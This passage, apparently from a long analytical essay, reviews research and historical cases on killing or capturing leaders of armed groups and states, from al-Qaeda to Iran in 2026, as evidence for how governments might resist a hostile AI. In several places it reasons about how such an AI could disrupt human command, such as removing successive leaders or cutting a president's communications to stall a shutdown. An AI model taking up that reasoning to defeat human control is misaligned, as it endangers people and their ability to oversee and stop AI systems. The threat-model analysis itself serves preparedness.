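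After American forces killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, the group standardized succession and set qualifications for its leaders. It then chose bureaucrats little known outside the movement over celebrities. Whiteside thinks Zarqawi's death helped the group by removing a controversial foreigner and pushing it to build an organization that could last.

The political scientist Megan Stewart points out a problem with Jordan's theory in the same Texas National Security Review roundtable. Most of the incidents in Jordan's data involved just nine organizations, and Islamist and separatist groups were targeted most. These groups may have been resilient because of their ideologies or because they had more practice at surviving such attacks. Stewart also notes that insurgents who control territory are typically large and bureaucratic and provide public services, so the data may mainly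 show that insurgents are tougher than small terrorist cells.

Whether an organization's resilience comes from structure or from practice matters for governments facing a hostile AI. Most governments already have the structure, but if resilience comes from practice, a ministry that has never lost its leadership may not know how to use that structure in an emergency.

Al-Qaeda after Osama bin Laden's death is harder to classify. The group took about six weeks to name Ayman al-Zawahiri as successor, and Price regarded the delay as a sign of instability. Jordan judged in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that bin Laden's death was unlikely to cause significant decline. Al-Qaeda survived, but Colin Clarke, another contributor to the roundtable, observes that Zawahiri struggled to inspire the same loyalty, and wonders whether bin Laden could have prevented the split that produced the Islamic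 State. A group that may spend years planning an attack can tolerate six weeks without a leader, but the same delay would be disastrous for people with two days to stop an AI from spreading.

### Fragmentation and negotiation

A group can also survive by splitting into several groups. In Mexico, attacks on drug cartel leaders created openings that other criminals fought to fill. Clarke cites research by Phil Williams and Paul Kan describing a "feeding frenzy" over territory, supply lines and markets, in which some newcomers were more violent than the original target.

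This is a failure for the Mexican government, which wanted less violence, but a hostile AI might be satisfied with it. Ten factions that each attack a few data centres could do more total damage than one cautious government, but they would find it harder to close all the data centres on the same day. Cartels are an imperfect guide because they compete for profits, while people resisting an AI would at least share an enemy, though they could still disagree about who should give the orders.

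Removing a leader may also change whether anyone can negotiate. Clarke distinguishes militants who reject any talks from those who would accept a political settlement, and notes that decapitation can bring either kind to power. A captured leader, unlike a dead one, may also still be able to tell the group to disband. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdish insurgent group PKK, in 1999, and Johnston credits the capture with the group's steep decline. Öcalan still had enough authority in 2025 that when he called from prison for the PKK to disband, the group announced that it would.

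Johnston found that, on average, killing leaders had a clear effect on whether governments won, while capturing them had a small and statistically uncertain effect. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing. Both results are weak evidence about the effects of isolating a leader, because a group knows when its leader is in prison and can appoint someone else.

### Hezbollah in 2024

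The Lebanese movement Hezbollah is a hard test of the idea that bureaucracy and popular support protect an organization. By 2024 it was about forty years old, ran schools and hospitals, and had a larger arsenal than many states. That September Israel killed several of its senior commanders, and on the 27th it killed Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader since 1992. About a week later another strike killed his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine. Hezbollah did not name a new leader until 29 October, when it chose Naim Qassem.

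Hezbollah did not collapse, and it was never wholly paralyzed. Its fighters resisted the Israeli ground invasion that began on 1 October, and it kept firing rockets throughout the month it had no formal leader. Qassem, Nasrallah's deputy, was already speaking for it in public. But on 27 November its new leadership accepted a ceasefire while the war in Gaza continued, although Nasrallah had insisted that Hezbollah would keep fighting until that war ended.

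Not all of this can be attributed to decapitation, because in the same weeks Israel also destroyed much of Hezbollah's arsenal, disrupted its communications, and killed or wounded thousands of its members. Any of these losses could explain why Hezbollah fired far fewer rockets than many people had expected before the war.

Appointing a new leader can help a group repair its command, but it does not replace lost weapons. On 24 November, Hezbollah fired one of its heaviest barrages in months, even though it had fewer weapons than in September. This suggests that disrupted command caused some of its earlier weakness. Disrupted command does not explain why Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire three days later, because its command had apparently improved by then. A leader with Nasrallah's authority might also have accepted the ceasefire after the same losses.

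Hezbollah's age and organization may have saved it from collapse, but they did not prevent a serious defeat. Jordan's theory is mainly about whether groups survive, and survival is not enough for people who must also stop an adversary in time.

### From armed groups to governments

Governments have more of the features linked to survival than any of these groups. They are usually older and larger, they have written rules of succession, and they do not have to hide. In Price's theory, terrorist groups depend on their leaders because the groups are violent, secret and held together by values, which makes their leaders powerful and hard to replace. The theory implies that decapitation should work less well against governments, which can recruit replacements openly.

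Jordan objects that this theory treats all terrorist groups as alike, when some of them pay salaries, keep records and write down their procedures. If Jordan is right, the important difference between organizations is how far each has turned its leader's job into a routine, and this applies to governments too. A tax office will keep collecting taxes without a minister, but deciding to shut down a country's power grid to stop an AI has never been routine.

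The statistics cannot be used to estimate how much safer governments are. Of the 131 groups in Price's data that lost a leader, only six had more than 10,000 members, and many city governments employ more people than that. Extending Price's formula to older organizations also gives absurd results. It would imply that losing a leader makes a 100-year-old state about 170 times less likely to end.

In the same models, terrorist groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end than groups without them, which is encouraging for governments that can help one another. But groups were more likely to end when they faced richer states. Price used wealth as a rough measure of an attacker's capability, and a hostile AI might be more capable than any state in the data.

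The public is harder to compare with the groups in these studies, because most people belong to no organization that exists to resist an AI. They have employers, churches, unions and local councils, many of them old and well run, but somebody would need to connect these. That job might fall to an emergency coalition only a few weeks old, with no agreed successor and no experience of losing a leader. It would resemble, at least in age, the groups Price found most vulnerable to decapitation.

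## Heads of state killed, nearly killed or dead in office

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts on heads of state before Johnston did the same for insurgent leaders. Because their study concerns governments, it is more relevant to resistance against a hostile AI than studies of armed groups are.

### Hits and misses

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) covers attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004, counting only the most powerful person in each country. It excludes coups, in which a group kills the leader to take over, and plots that failed before anyone fired a gun or set off a bomb. It lists 298 serious attempts, 59 of which killed the leader.

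Jones and Olken compared the 59 deaths with the 239 escapes. They argue that once an attack is under way, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of Adolf Hitler, who escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because he left 13 minutes before it exploded.

Jones and Olken then checked whether the cases in which leaders died had differed beforehand from those in which they survived. Apart from the type of weapon, the features of the attack and the situation of the country did little to predict who survived. Their case for luck is stronger than Johnston's. Skill and good intelligence can decide whether an attacker gets near a leader, but Jones and Olken count only the attempts that got that far.

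A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Its later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. Both effects lasted a decade or more. In democracies, killing the leader did not substantially change institutions.

Thirteen points is a large effect for one death, but it amounts to about one extra move towards democracy for every eight autocrats killed. Failed attempts may account for part of the gap. If killing an autocrat raised the chance of democratization by 10 points and a narrow escape lowered it by 3, the gap would be 13. Jones and Olken examined this in a further analysis, which NBER describes as less conclusive. It suggested that deaths matter much more than escapes, but that an escape may slightly reduce the chance of democratization, perhaps because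 the surviving autocrat cracks down on the opposition.

A state moving towards democracy is still working, not paralyzed, because somebody has to write the new laws and run the elections. The result for democracies also needs care, because policy can change while institutions stay the same. When an Israeli extremist killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995, Shimon Peres took over that night. Within weeks the army was leaving West Bank cities, as Rabin had agreed with the Palestinians. The following May, Peres narrowly lost an election to Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of those agreements. The Israeli government never stopped functioning, but the killing may well have changed its later policy.

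A change in policy could help a hostile AI if the new leader were less willing to resist. But Pape warned that successors are hard to predict, and someone who takes office because an AI killed the last president is unlikely to be less worried about AI.

### Effects on wars

Jones and Olken also found that killing a leader intensified small conflicts and may have hastened the end of large ones. These results are less certain than the one on democracy because they rest on fewer cases. Only some of the 59 deaths happened in countries already at war, and Jones and Olken divided those again by the size of the war.

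Numbers that small leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose ten of the deaths and forty of the escapes happened during small wars, and half of those wars would have intensified anyway. The share of wars that intensified would then differ between the two groups by at least 35 percentage points about one time in twenty by chance alone, so only a very large effect would stand out. Jones and Olken mention only the small conflicts in their abstract, and the NBER summary qualifies the result on large ones with "perhaps".

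These results suggest that killing a president could make early resistance to an AI fiercer, if that resistance resembled a small conflict. The possible effect on large wars is harder to apply, because an earlier end to a war could favor either side, and because the states in these wars could negotiate with each other, which may not be possible with a hostile AI.

### Which countries become unstable

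*The Political Consequences of Assassination* (Iqbal and Zorn, 2008) examines every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 to see whether unrest, instability or civil war followed. The effect on instability was greatest where succession was informal and unregulated.

Iqbal and Zorn's data set, described in Oxford University Press' *Codebook for democratic instability data*, covers 157 countries year by year and includes population, income and earlier democracy scores, so a comparison can allow for these. But comparing years with and without an assassination gives weaker evidence than comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts the leader survived, because assassins may strike when a country is already falling apart. *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, found that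 heads of state are most at risk in authoritarian states without regulated succession. Some of the instability that Iqbal and Zorn attribute to assassinations in such states may therefore have begun earlier.

Some armed groups may have become resilient through practice at losing leaders, but few governments have had that practice. According to an NBER study, a leader's annual risk of assassination peaked at nearly 1 percent in the 1910s and had fallen below 0.3 percent by the time of the study. At that rate, the average country would have a leader assassinated less than once every 300 years.

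### Rulers who die naturally

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that dictatorships seldom collapse when the dictator dies of illness or old age, though people often expect them to because the dictator seems indispensable. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that the same group was still in power under the same rules in 87 percent of cases a year after the death and in 76 percent after five years.

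When autocrats left office in other ways, only 43 percent of regimes lasted a year. This comparison makes a ruler's death look less harmful to a regime than it is, because the other exits include coups and revolts, which are often attempts to end the regime. Rulers who die in office are also those nobody managed to remove, and they had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest. The 87 percent survival rate after a ruler's death is more useful on its own, and means that about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year.

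Even when a ruler's death brought down the regime, somebody usually took charge, so the fall of a regime did not have to mean the collapse of the state. A new autocracy had replaced the regime by the following year in 70 percent of these cases, and the other 30 percent led to democracy.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this stability by self-interest. The people around a dead ruler had chosen to support him, and infighting could lose them their privileges, so they have good reason to unite behind somebody new. Uzbekistan's elite did so when President Islam Karimov died in September 2016. The constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite smoothly transferred it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. However, rumours that Karimov was gravely ill had circulated for several weeks, so the elite may have had time to agree on a successor, which an assassination would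 not allow.

Highly personal dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, collapsed in 22 percent of cases when the ruler died, compared with 6 percent for more institutionalized ones. This fits Iqbal and Zorn's finding, but the difference is based on perhaps ten to twenty collapses in total.

### What succession rules do

Europe's monarchies are a better test of succession rules because there were many more of them and their rules differed. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) describes a dilemma every ruler faced. If nobody knew who would rule next, nobles expected a struggle when the ruler died and had reason to prepare for it or even start it early. Naming an heir solves this coordination problem, which is like the one facing Schelling's mob, by giving everyone the same person to support. But an heir gains from the ruler's death and may try to bring it about.

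Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases the dilemma because a son is usually young enough to wait for the throne, while a brother close to the ruler's age may not be. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 states between 1000 and 1800.

| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Brother inherits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost power to domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
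| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, which would make the rule a sign of stability and not a cause. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the 12 states that had changed their succession rule. The risk of losing power was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election.

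They counted a law as in force only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived the first year. Their results therefore apply to rules that people had already obeyed, and provide less support for an emergency plan that nobody has used.

The table also includes rulers who lost power while alive, whereas decapitation raises the question of what happens after a death. A further study by Kokkonen and Sundell addresses this question across 28 states over 800 years. They used natural deaths because political unrest does not usually affect when these happen. Opalo quotes the main findings in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022),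 by one of their co-authors, adds that the instability ended only when a new monarch was established on the throne.

Primogeniture had a drawback, because the eldest son might be a child or incompetent. Election and inheritance by brothers were more likely to produce adults who could lead an army. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, and primogeniture became an advantage against them only after 200 to 300 years. A modern rule that names a successor at once has a similar weakness in an AI crisis, because the person next in line may know nothing about AI.

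### Successors in modern autocracies

Modern dictators face the same dilemma as medieval kings. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that most avoid naming a successor for fear of helping a rival build support. This makes the dictators harder to overthrow, but probably makes their states easier to decapitate.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a constitution can solve the problem of succession. African autocracies that formally named the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Naming a successor was not enough on its own, because successors without a power base were ineffective. A vice president has access to state resources, which discourages other factions from challenging the succession. The same reasoning suggests that a government preparing for decapitation should give its deputies staff and authority before they need them.

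Researchers disagree about how much political parties help. In a paper presented at the New Economic School in Moscow, Meng used data on successions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think strong parties make a regime more likely to outlast its ruler. Both could be right, since a regime can survive a violent change of leader.

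Sharman, who studied 103 countries, argues that autocrats name a successor only when the risk of a coup is already low, so naming one may not make them safer. The vice presidents Meng studied may therefore have taken over peacefully because their countries were already stable. In a book on 46 African countries, Meng partly answers this objection by comparing weak leaders with one another, finding that those who built institutions were less likely to face coup attempts. But the institutions included term limits and power-sharing in cabinets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of succession rules.

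### One death at a time

Succession rules work only if a successor is alive to take over. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that elites under primogeniture could easily predict the next ruler as long as the monarch had living sons. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, only 56 percent of monarchs under primogeniture were succeeded by a son. Monarchs succeeded by sons were much less likely to lose power than those succeeded by brothers. An attacker who killed both a king and his heir could bring back the uncertainty that primogeniture was meant to remove.

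Nearly all the evidence from heads of state concerns the loss of one person. Peres and Mirziyoyev were already senior politicians when they took over, and the officials and officers who had to accept their authority were still at work. Losing many leaders at once could remove both the successor and the people whose support the successor needs.

Most of these studies also measure outcomes over a year or more, so they would miss a week of paralysis, just as the studies of armed groups would.

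## Enemy leaders targeted in wars between states

Histories of wars often record who gave orders on a particular day, so they can show these short gaps in command. The broadest collection of cases is Hosmer's *Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (RAND, 2001), which examines 24 attempts or plans, most of them American, to remove an enemy leader since the Second World War.

### Hosmer's 24 cases

Hosmer sorted the cases by method: attacking the leader directly, encouraging a coup, supporting a rebellion, or invading. Direct American attacks killed only one senior enemy leader, the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. Fidel Castro, Muammar Qaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milošević survived them. Coups that the United States sponsored or approved succeeded only in Iran in 1953 and South Vietnam in 1963, and the only US-backed rebellion to bring down a government was in Guatemala in 1954. In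 all three countries, the government had little support from its own army.

Invasion worked in all three cases, Grenada, Panama and Haiti. Hosmer argues that it worked because the invaders broke up the armies and security services that had kept the old rulers in power, which removing one person does not do. However, all three countries had very weak forces.

Part of this record is out of date, because Hosmer finished the research in March 2001. The United States and Israel have since killed bin Laden, Nasrallah and Khamenei, so attackers now seem much more likely to hit their targets. Hosmer's other main finding was that even successful attacks rarely changed the enemy's policy. That finding doesn't depend on the attackers' accuracy, so it is more useful here.

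Some attacks that failed to kill a leader still disrupted his work. After American aircraft bombed Qaddafi's compound in 1986, he abandoned it and spent months moving around Libya. Witnesses described him as shaken and confused. Terrorist incidents involving Libya fell from 19 that year to 6 in each of the next two years, but European governments had also sent many Libyan diplomats home, which made attacks harder to organize. In December 1988, a bomb that Hosmer attributes to Qaddafi destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

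Other attacks strengthened the target. In July 1993 American helicopters attacked a meeting of senior officials and clan elders allied with Mohamed Farah Aideed, a Somali faction leader fighting United Nations peacekeepers. The Red Cross counted 54 dead. Aideed's organization was in disarray only briefly before new leaders took over. Rivals in his own clan had come close to driving him out of the capital several times, but the attack increased his support inside the clan and beyond it by rallying people against the attackers, much like the public incident that can set off Schelling's mob. That October his militia killed 18 Americans in a single battle, and President Clinton announced that US forces would leave.

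Hosmer's cases cannot show how much difference attacking a leader makes. They include no comparable wars in which nobody tried to remove the leader, and the United States was usually bombing, blockading or sanctioning the country at the same time.

### Losing a gifted commander

Before deciding to attack Yamamoto in April 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked whether Japan could find a better replacement. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, thought no other Japanese admiral had Yamamoto's stature, experience or charisma, according to *Operation Vengeance*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018). American fighters shot down Yamamoto's aircraft on 18 April.

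Mineichi Koga took command of the fleet within days, although Japan did not announce Yamamoto's death until 21 May. Layton seems to have been right about the quality of the replacement. Koga died eleven months after Yamamoto, and Time remarked that he had "done no great deeds". Cox calls Yamamoto's death a major blow to the Japanese navy's morale, but Hosmer doubts that it much harmed Japan's conduct of the war.

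The Japanese navy was already losing. It had been defeated at Midway and Guadalcanal, and American shipyards were building carriers much faster than Japan could. Yamamoto was also a less reliable commander than his reputation suggests. He was responsible for the disaster at Midway, and two days before his death he ended an air offensive believing it had succeeded, because he had accepted his pilots' wildly exaggerated claims. Japan had lost about 55 aircraft in the offensive and the United States about 25. Koga may have done worse than Yamamoto would have, but nobody can separate the effect of the change in command from the effects of a failing war.

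When British officers were planning to assassinate Hitler in 1944, opponents of the plan argued that he was more useful to the Allies alive because he was such a bad strategist.

Qassem Soleimani was valuable to Iran largely because of his personal relationships. He led the Quds Force, which works with armed groups abroad, and had spent two decades getting to know their leaders. An American drone killed him in Baghdad on 3 January 2020, and Iran named his deputy, Esmail Qaani, as successor the same day. Qaani was widely thought to have less influence over Iraq's militias, but Iran's alliances survived. After October 2023, its partners in Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq all attacked Israel or American forces.

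The killing also made Iran more dangerous to the people who had ordered it. According to South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026), the killing brought Iran and the United States to the brink of war, and Iranian officials then authorized attempts to kill Donald Trump and his senior aides, even after they had left office.

Ukraine has killed at least ten Russian generals since 2022. Its officials have claimed more, but some of the generals they reported dead later turned up alive. Several died in the first months, when senior officers went close to the front to sort out a disorganized invasion. Their deaths probably added to the confusion, but poor supply and heavy losses among ordinary soldiers also contributed to Russia's retreat from Kyiv that spring.

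The summer of 2023 is more informative because Russia lost three senior officers on one front during a major Ukrainian offensive in the south. In June, Ukraine killed Sergei Goryachev, the chief of staff of a Russian army there, and in July it killed Oleg Tsokov, deputy commander of Russia's Southern Military District. The same week, Russia dismissed Ivan Popov, who commanded another army on the southern front, after he complained about how his superiors were running the war. The Russian defence, which relied on minefields and trenches prepared months earlier, held. Pape's theory would predict that losing commanders matters least on a static front like this one.

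In all of these cases, somebody with authority to give orders was still in place or soon took over. Japan and Iran were disrupted by the loss of skill and personal connections, but they could still make decisions. A state loses that ability only if a post stays empty or the person who fills it cannot get orders obeyed. The two losses would also need different remedies in an AI crisis. If an AI killed the engineer who best understood it, other engineers would do the same work more slowly or less well. But if it removed the only official with authority to shut down a power grid, the country might be unable to act at all, however many capable engineers it had.

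### Saddam Hussein and Dzhokhar Dudayev

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition tried to kill Saddam Hussein by bombing the palaces and bunkers he might have been using. Saddam spent the war in ordinary houses in Baghdad, where he continued to govern and received a Soviet envoy and an American television reporter. Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground offensive. Hosmer thinks Saddam then accepted the ceasefire terms at once because he feared the coalition would march on Baghdad.

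Saddam survived partly because of American restraint. An air commander told an interviewer that planners had very good intelligence on Saddam's location in the last days of the war, but he was in a residential area. In 1995 the CIA ordered one of its officers to discourage Kurdish fighters from ambushing Saddam, because a presidential order banned assassination. A hostile AI might show no such restraint, so these failures may understate its chances of success.

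The United States opened its invasion of Iraq on 20 March 2003 with an unsuccessful strike on Saddam Hussein. Human Rights Watch (2003) counted 50 strikes on senior Iraqi leaders during the invasion, some of them in residential areas. None killed its intended target. One strike in Baghdad on 7 April killed 18 civilians, and residents said they had seen no sign of Saddam or any other official there. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated in detail killed 42 civilians.

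Baghdad fell on 9 April. A ground army had defeated the Iraqi government in three weeks, and none of those leaders had been killed in a strike. If one of the 50 strikes had killed Saddam, many people would probably have credited it with the government's collapse, and the case would now look like strong evidence for decapitation. American troops captured Saddam that December, but the insurgency against them grew the following year. By then they were fighting scattered groups that did not need his orders.

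Russia killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the president of Chechnya, a republic fighting for independence, in a missile strike on 21 April 1996. His vice president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, succeeded him within days. Hosmer reports that Chechen commanders accepted Yandarbiyev because they wanted to be seen following their constitution and to avoid giving Russia divisions to exploit. Their war aim did not change, and their military leader, Aslan Maskhadov, who directed most of the fighting, was still alive.

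Dudayev's death may have helped Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, for a few weeks by making peace talks easier before an election. Soon after Yeltsin won, his government broke the agreement and bombed a village where almost the whole Chechen leadership was meeting, but the leaders all escaped. In August the Chechens recaptured their capital, Grozny, and Russia agreed to withdraw all its troops, less than five months after killing Dudayev. A successful attack on the village would have tested Chechen resistance much more than Dudayev's death did, because it could have killed Yandarbiyev and the commanders whose support he needed.

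### Kyiv, February 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russian troops landed by helicopter at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, hoping to bring in a larger force and seize the capital. Ukrainian officials said Russia had also sent teams to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky. American officials thought Kyiv might fall within days, and the US government offered to help Zelensky leave, but he refused. On the evening of 25 February he posted a short video from the street outside his office, with his prime minister and closest aides beside him, to show that they had stayed.

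Kyiv gives more reason than any other case in this section to think that a leader can matter at the start of a war. Ukrainians faced a coordination problem that weekend as they decided whether to report for duty, stay at their desks or flee. Foreign governments had a similar problem, because weapons sent to a government that collapses the next day are wasted or end up in enemy hands. On the 26th Germany, which had refused for weeks to arm Ukraine, agreed to send anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons. A poll taken that weekend found that 91 percent of Ukrainians supported Zelensky's actions, about three times as many as in December.

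The resistance began before Zelensky's video, which limits how much of it can be credited to him. Ukrainian troops counterattacked at Hostomel on the first day and prevented Russia from using the airport as planned. Commanders around other cities were already fighting. Approval ratings often jump when a country is invaded, whoever leads it, and Germany was also under heavy pressure from its allies. Zelensky's decision to stay probably did more to persuade people in the following days that the resistance would last than to start it.

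It is unclear what would have happened if Russia had killed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The speaker of parliament was next in line and might have rallied the country around a dead president. Fleeing, unlike being killed at his post, would have shown that Zelensky expected to lose. When Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, fled Kabul in August 2021, the Taliban entered the city the same day, but the Afghan army had mostly disintegrated by then, so his departure was partly a result of the collapse. Ukraine's experience is therefore stronger evidence that a leader can help by staying than that killing him would have stopped the resistance.

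Cutting off Zelensky's communications might have served Russia better than assassinating him. On 26 February the speaker of Russia's parliament claimed that Zelensky had left Kyiv, and a fake video of him surrendering appeared in March. Zelensky could answer both because he could still reach the public. If he had been alive but silent for three days, his ministers and other governments might have waited to see who was in charge.

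### Maduro and the willing successor

Venezuela came closest to capitulating. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, killing dozens of security and military officials in the raid. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president two days later. The governing party and the army remained in place.

Rodríguez has given way to many American demands, above all on oil. In September the US energy secretary came to Caracas to sign agreements with the oil companies Chevron and Eni. At her joint press conference with the secretary, Rodríguez promised elections, but only once the country was ready, and gave no date (Guevara, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*). Nederr had already observed in June, in *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU*, that she was yielding to the American agenda while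 keeping her own conditions on the transition.

It is unclear whether the delay is an act of defiance, because eight months after the raid Washington also thought Venezuela was unprepared for a democratic vote, according to Rey Maté's *Sin elecciones a la vista* (2026). La Verdad's *EE. UU. espera que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) reports that the United States expects Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027. In November she was still acting president, and Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) quotes her as saying she did not know whether she would run.

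Capturing Maduro produced this result because his successor, Rodríguez, preferred a deal to a fight and could get others to accept one. Rajan (2026), in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*, argues that Maduro had held the regime together by sharing drug trafficking profits with officers and officials. People who support a president for money have little reason to die for him if they can keep their positions under his successor. Rajan also says that Rodríguez coordinated with American officials beforehand and had welcomed the idea of removing Maduro. If that is right, the operation was partly a coup with outside help, so it provides less evidence about what happens when an attack takes the whole leadership by surprise.

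Some people hoped to repeat this in Iran. On the day of the strike that killed Khamenei, *Donald Trump's Strategy of Decapitation* (Doran, 2026) described a plan that relied on pragmatic insiders, perhaps army officers, to step forward and negotiate. Such people may exist in any government, but the attacker also needs one of them to win the succession and be obeyed.

An attacker might try to get such a successor by removing one leader after another. If each new leader has a 25 percent chance of preferring a deal, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of four successive replacements will prefer one. This assumes that the killings do not change the odds. In practice, each killing may anger the people who choose the next leader, or leave a successor too weak to make the army accept a surrender.

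Decapitation can also remove the person best able to make peace. In November 1944 an American general proposed bombing Emperor Hirohito's palace in Tokyo, but his superior set the idea aside as premature. The following August, Japan's cabinet was divided over whether to surrender, and Hirohito broke the deadlock by ordering it to accept the Allied terms. If he had been killed, the throne would have passed to an 11-year-old. Hosmer thinks the war would probably have lasted longer without Hirohito. France removed a possible negotiator in 1956, when it seized the Algerian independence leader Ahmed Ben Bella during secret peace contacts. His capture ended a power struggle within the independence movement in favour of the harder-line leaders inside Algeria, and the Algerian war went on until 1962.

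A hostile AI that wanted human leaders to capitulate would need a successor to believe its promises. Rodríguez had some reason to believe Washington, which wanted Venezuelan oil and did not want to govern the country. An AI that expected to stop needing people would have less reason to keep its word. A frightened successor might still accept its terms, particularly if the AI had just killed everyone who refused.

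## The killing of Iran's leadership in 2025 and 2026

Iran has faced decapitation on a larger scale than any other modern state. Chechnya lost one president and narrowly avoided losing the rest of its leadership. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader, two successive commanders of its Revolutionary Guards and two successive chiefs of its armed forces, along with many officials below them. The Guards are the elite force that protects the Islamic Republic and controls its missiles.

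Iran was still fighting in December 2026, so the attacks did not cause the state to collapse. Observers disagree about how badly the attacks disrupted it and who has run the country since.

### The twelve-day war

Before dawn on 13 June 2025, Israel killed Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards; Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the armed forces; and several other generals and nuclear scientists. Ali Khamenei was unhurt and appointed successors to Salami and Bagheri the same day. Iran launched about 100 drones at Israel within hours, but its first large missile barrage came only that evening. Israel had killed the head of the Guards' missile force, but it was also bombing launchers, so the loss of commanders may not explain the whole delay. Iran kept firing until a ceasefire on 24 June.

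Commanding Iran's headquarters for joint operations became especially dangerous. Israel killed its commander, Gholam Ali Rashid, on the first day. Four days later it attacked his successor, Ali Shadmani, who died of his wounds. Iran appointed a third commander and at first kept the name secret. The secrecy probably did it little harm, because it could still tell the officers who needed to know.

This war was a limited test, because the man with the authority to replace everyone else was still alive.

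### 28 February 2026

The second war began when a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed Khamenei. *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), by the news agency AFP, reports that Mohammad Pakpour and Abdolrahim Mousavi, who had replaced Salami and Bagheri eight months earlier, were killed the same day. So were the defence minister and Mohammad Shirazi, who coordinated the branches of the security forces from Khamenei's office.

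Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf within hours, before it had a new supreme leader. Its officials at first insisted that Khamenei had survived, and state television announced his death only the next morning, according to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026).

Iran lost more leaders in 2026 than in June 2025, yet it fired its missiles sooner. Stewart suspected that armed groups become more resilient through practice, and the same may be true of Iran, which had spent eight months expecting another attack.

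The formal succession took longer. Since 1989 Iran's constitution has provided for a temporary council when a supreme leader dies, and on 1 March the council took over. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, the head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, and a senior cleric, Alireza Arafi. On paper they were weaker than a supreme leader, because they needed the approval of three-quarters of another body, the Expediency Council, to declare war or peace or to appoint the top commanders. This rule guards against abuse of power by caretakers, but it could also slow them in an emergency.

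Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader about a week after the strike, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). The Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses the supreme leader. In 1989, it chose Ali Khamenei within a day of the death of the republic's founder, Ruhollah Khomeini, but Khomeini had been ill beforehand and Tehran was not being bombed.

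The killing continued after the succession. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, who ran the Supreme National Security Council. AFP judged that he was probably Iran's biggest loss after Khamenei. The commander of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, died the same day, and the intelligence minister died the next.

The death of the Guards' naval chief, Alireza Tangsiri, is an unusually clear test of what removing one commander can do. Israel's defence minister had called him directly responsible for mining and blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed before the war. Iran's navy did not give up the operation when it lost him. In early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait, and more tankers were coming under attack. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through in recent months,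 so the closure is far from complete, but those ships had American escorts.

### Checking the official explanation

On the second day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to fight, and credited what he called "Decentralized Mosaic Defense". Many accounts of the war have repeated his explanation for Iran's survival.

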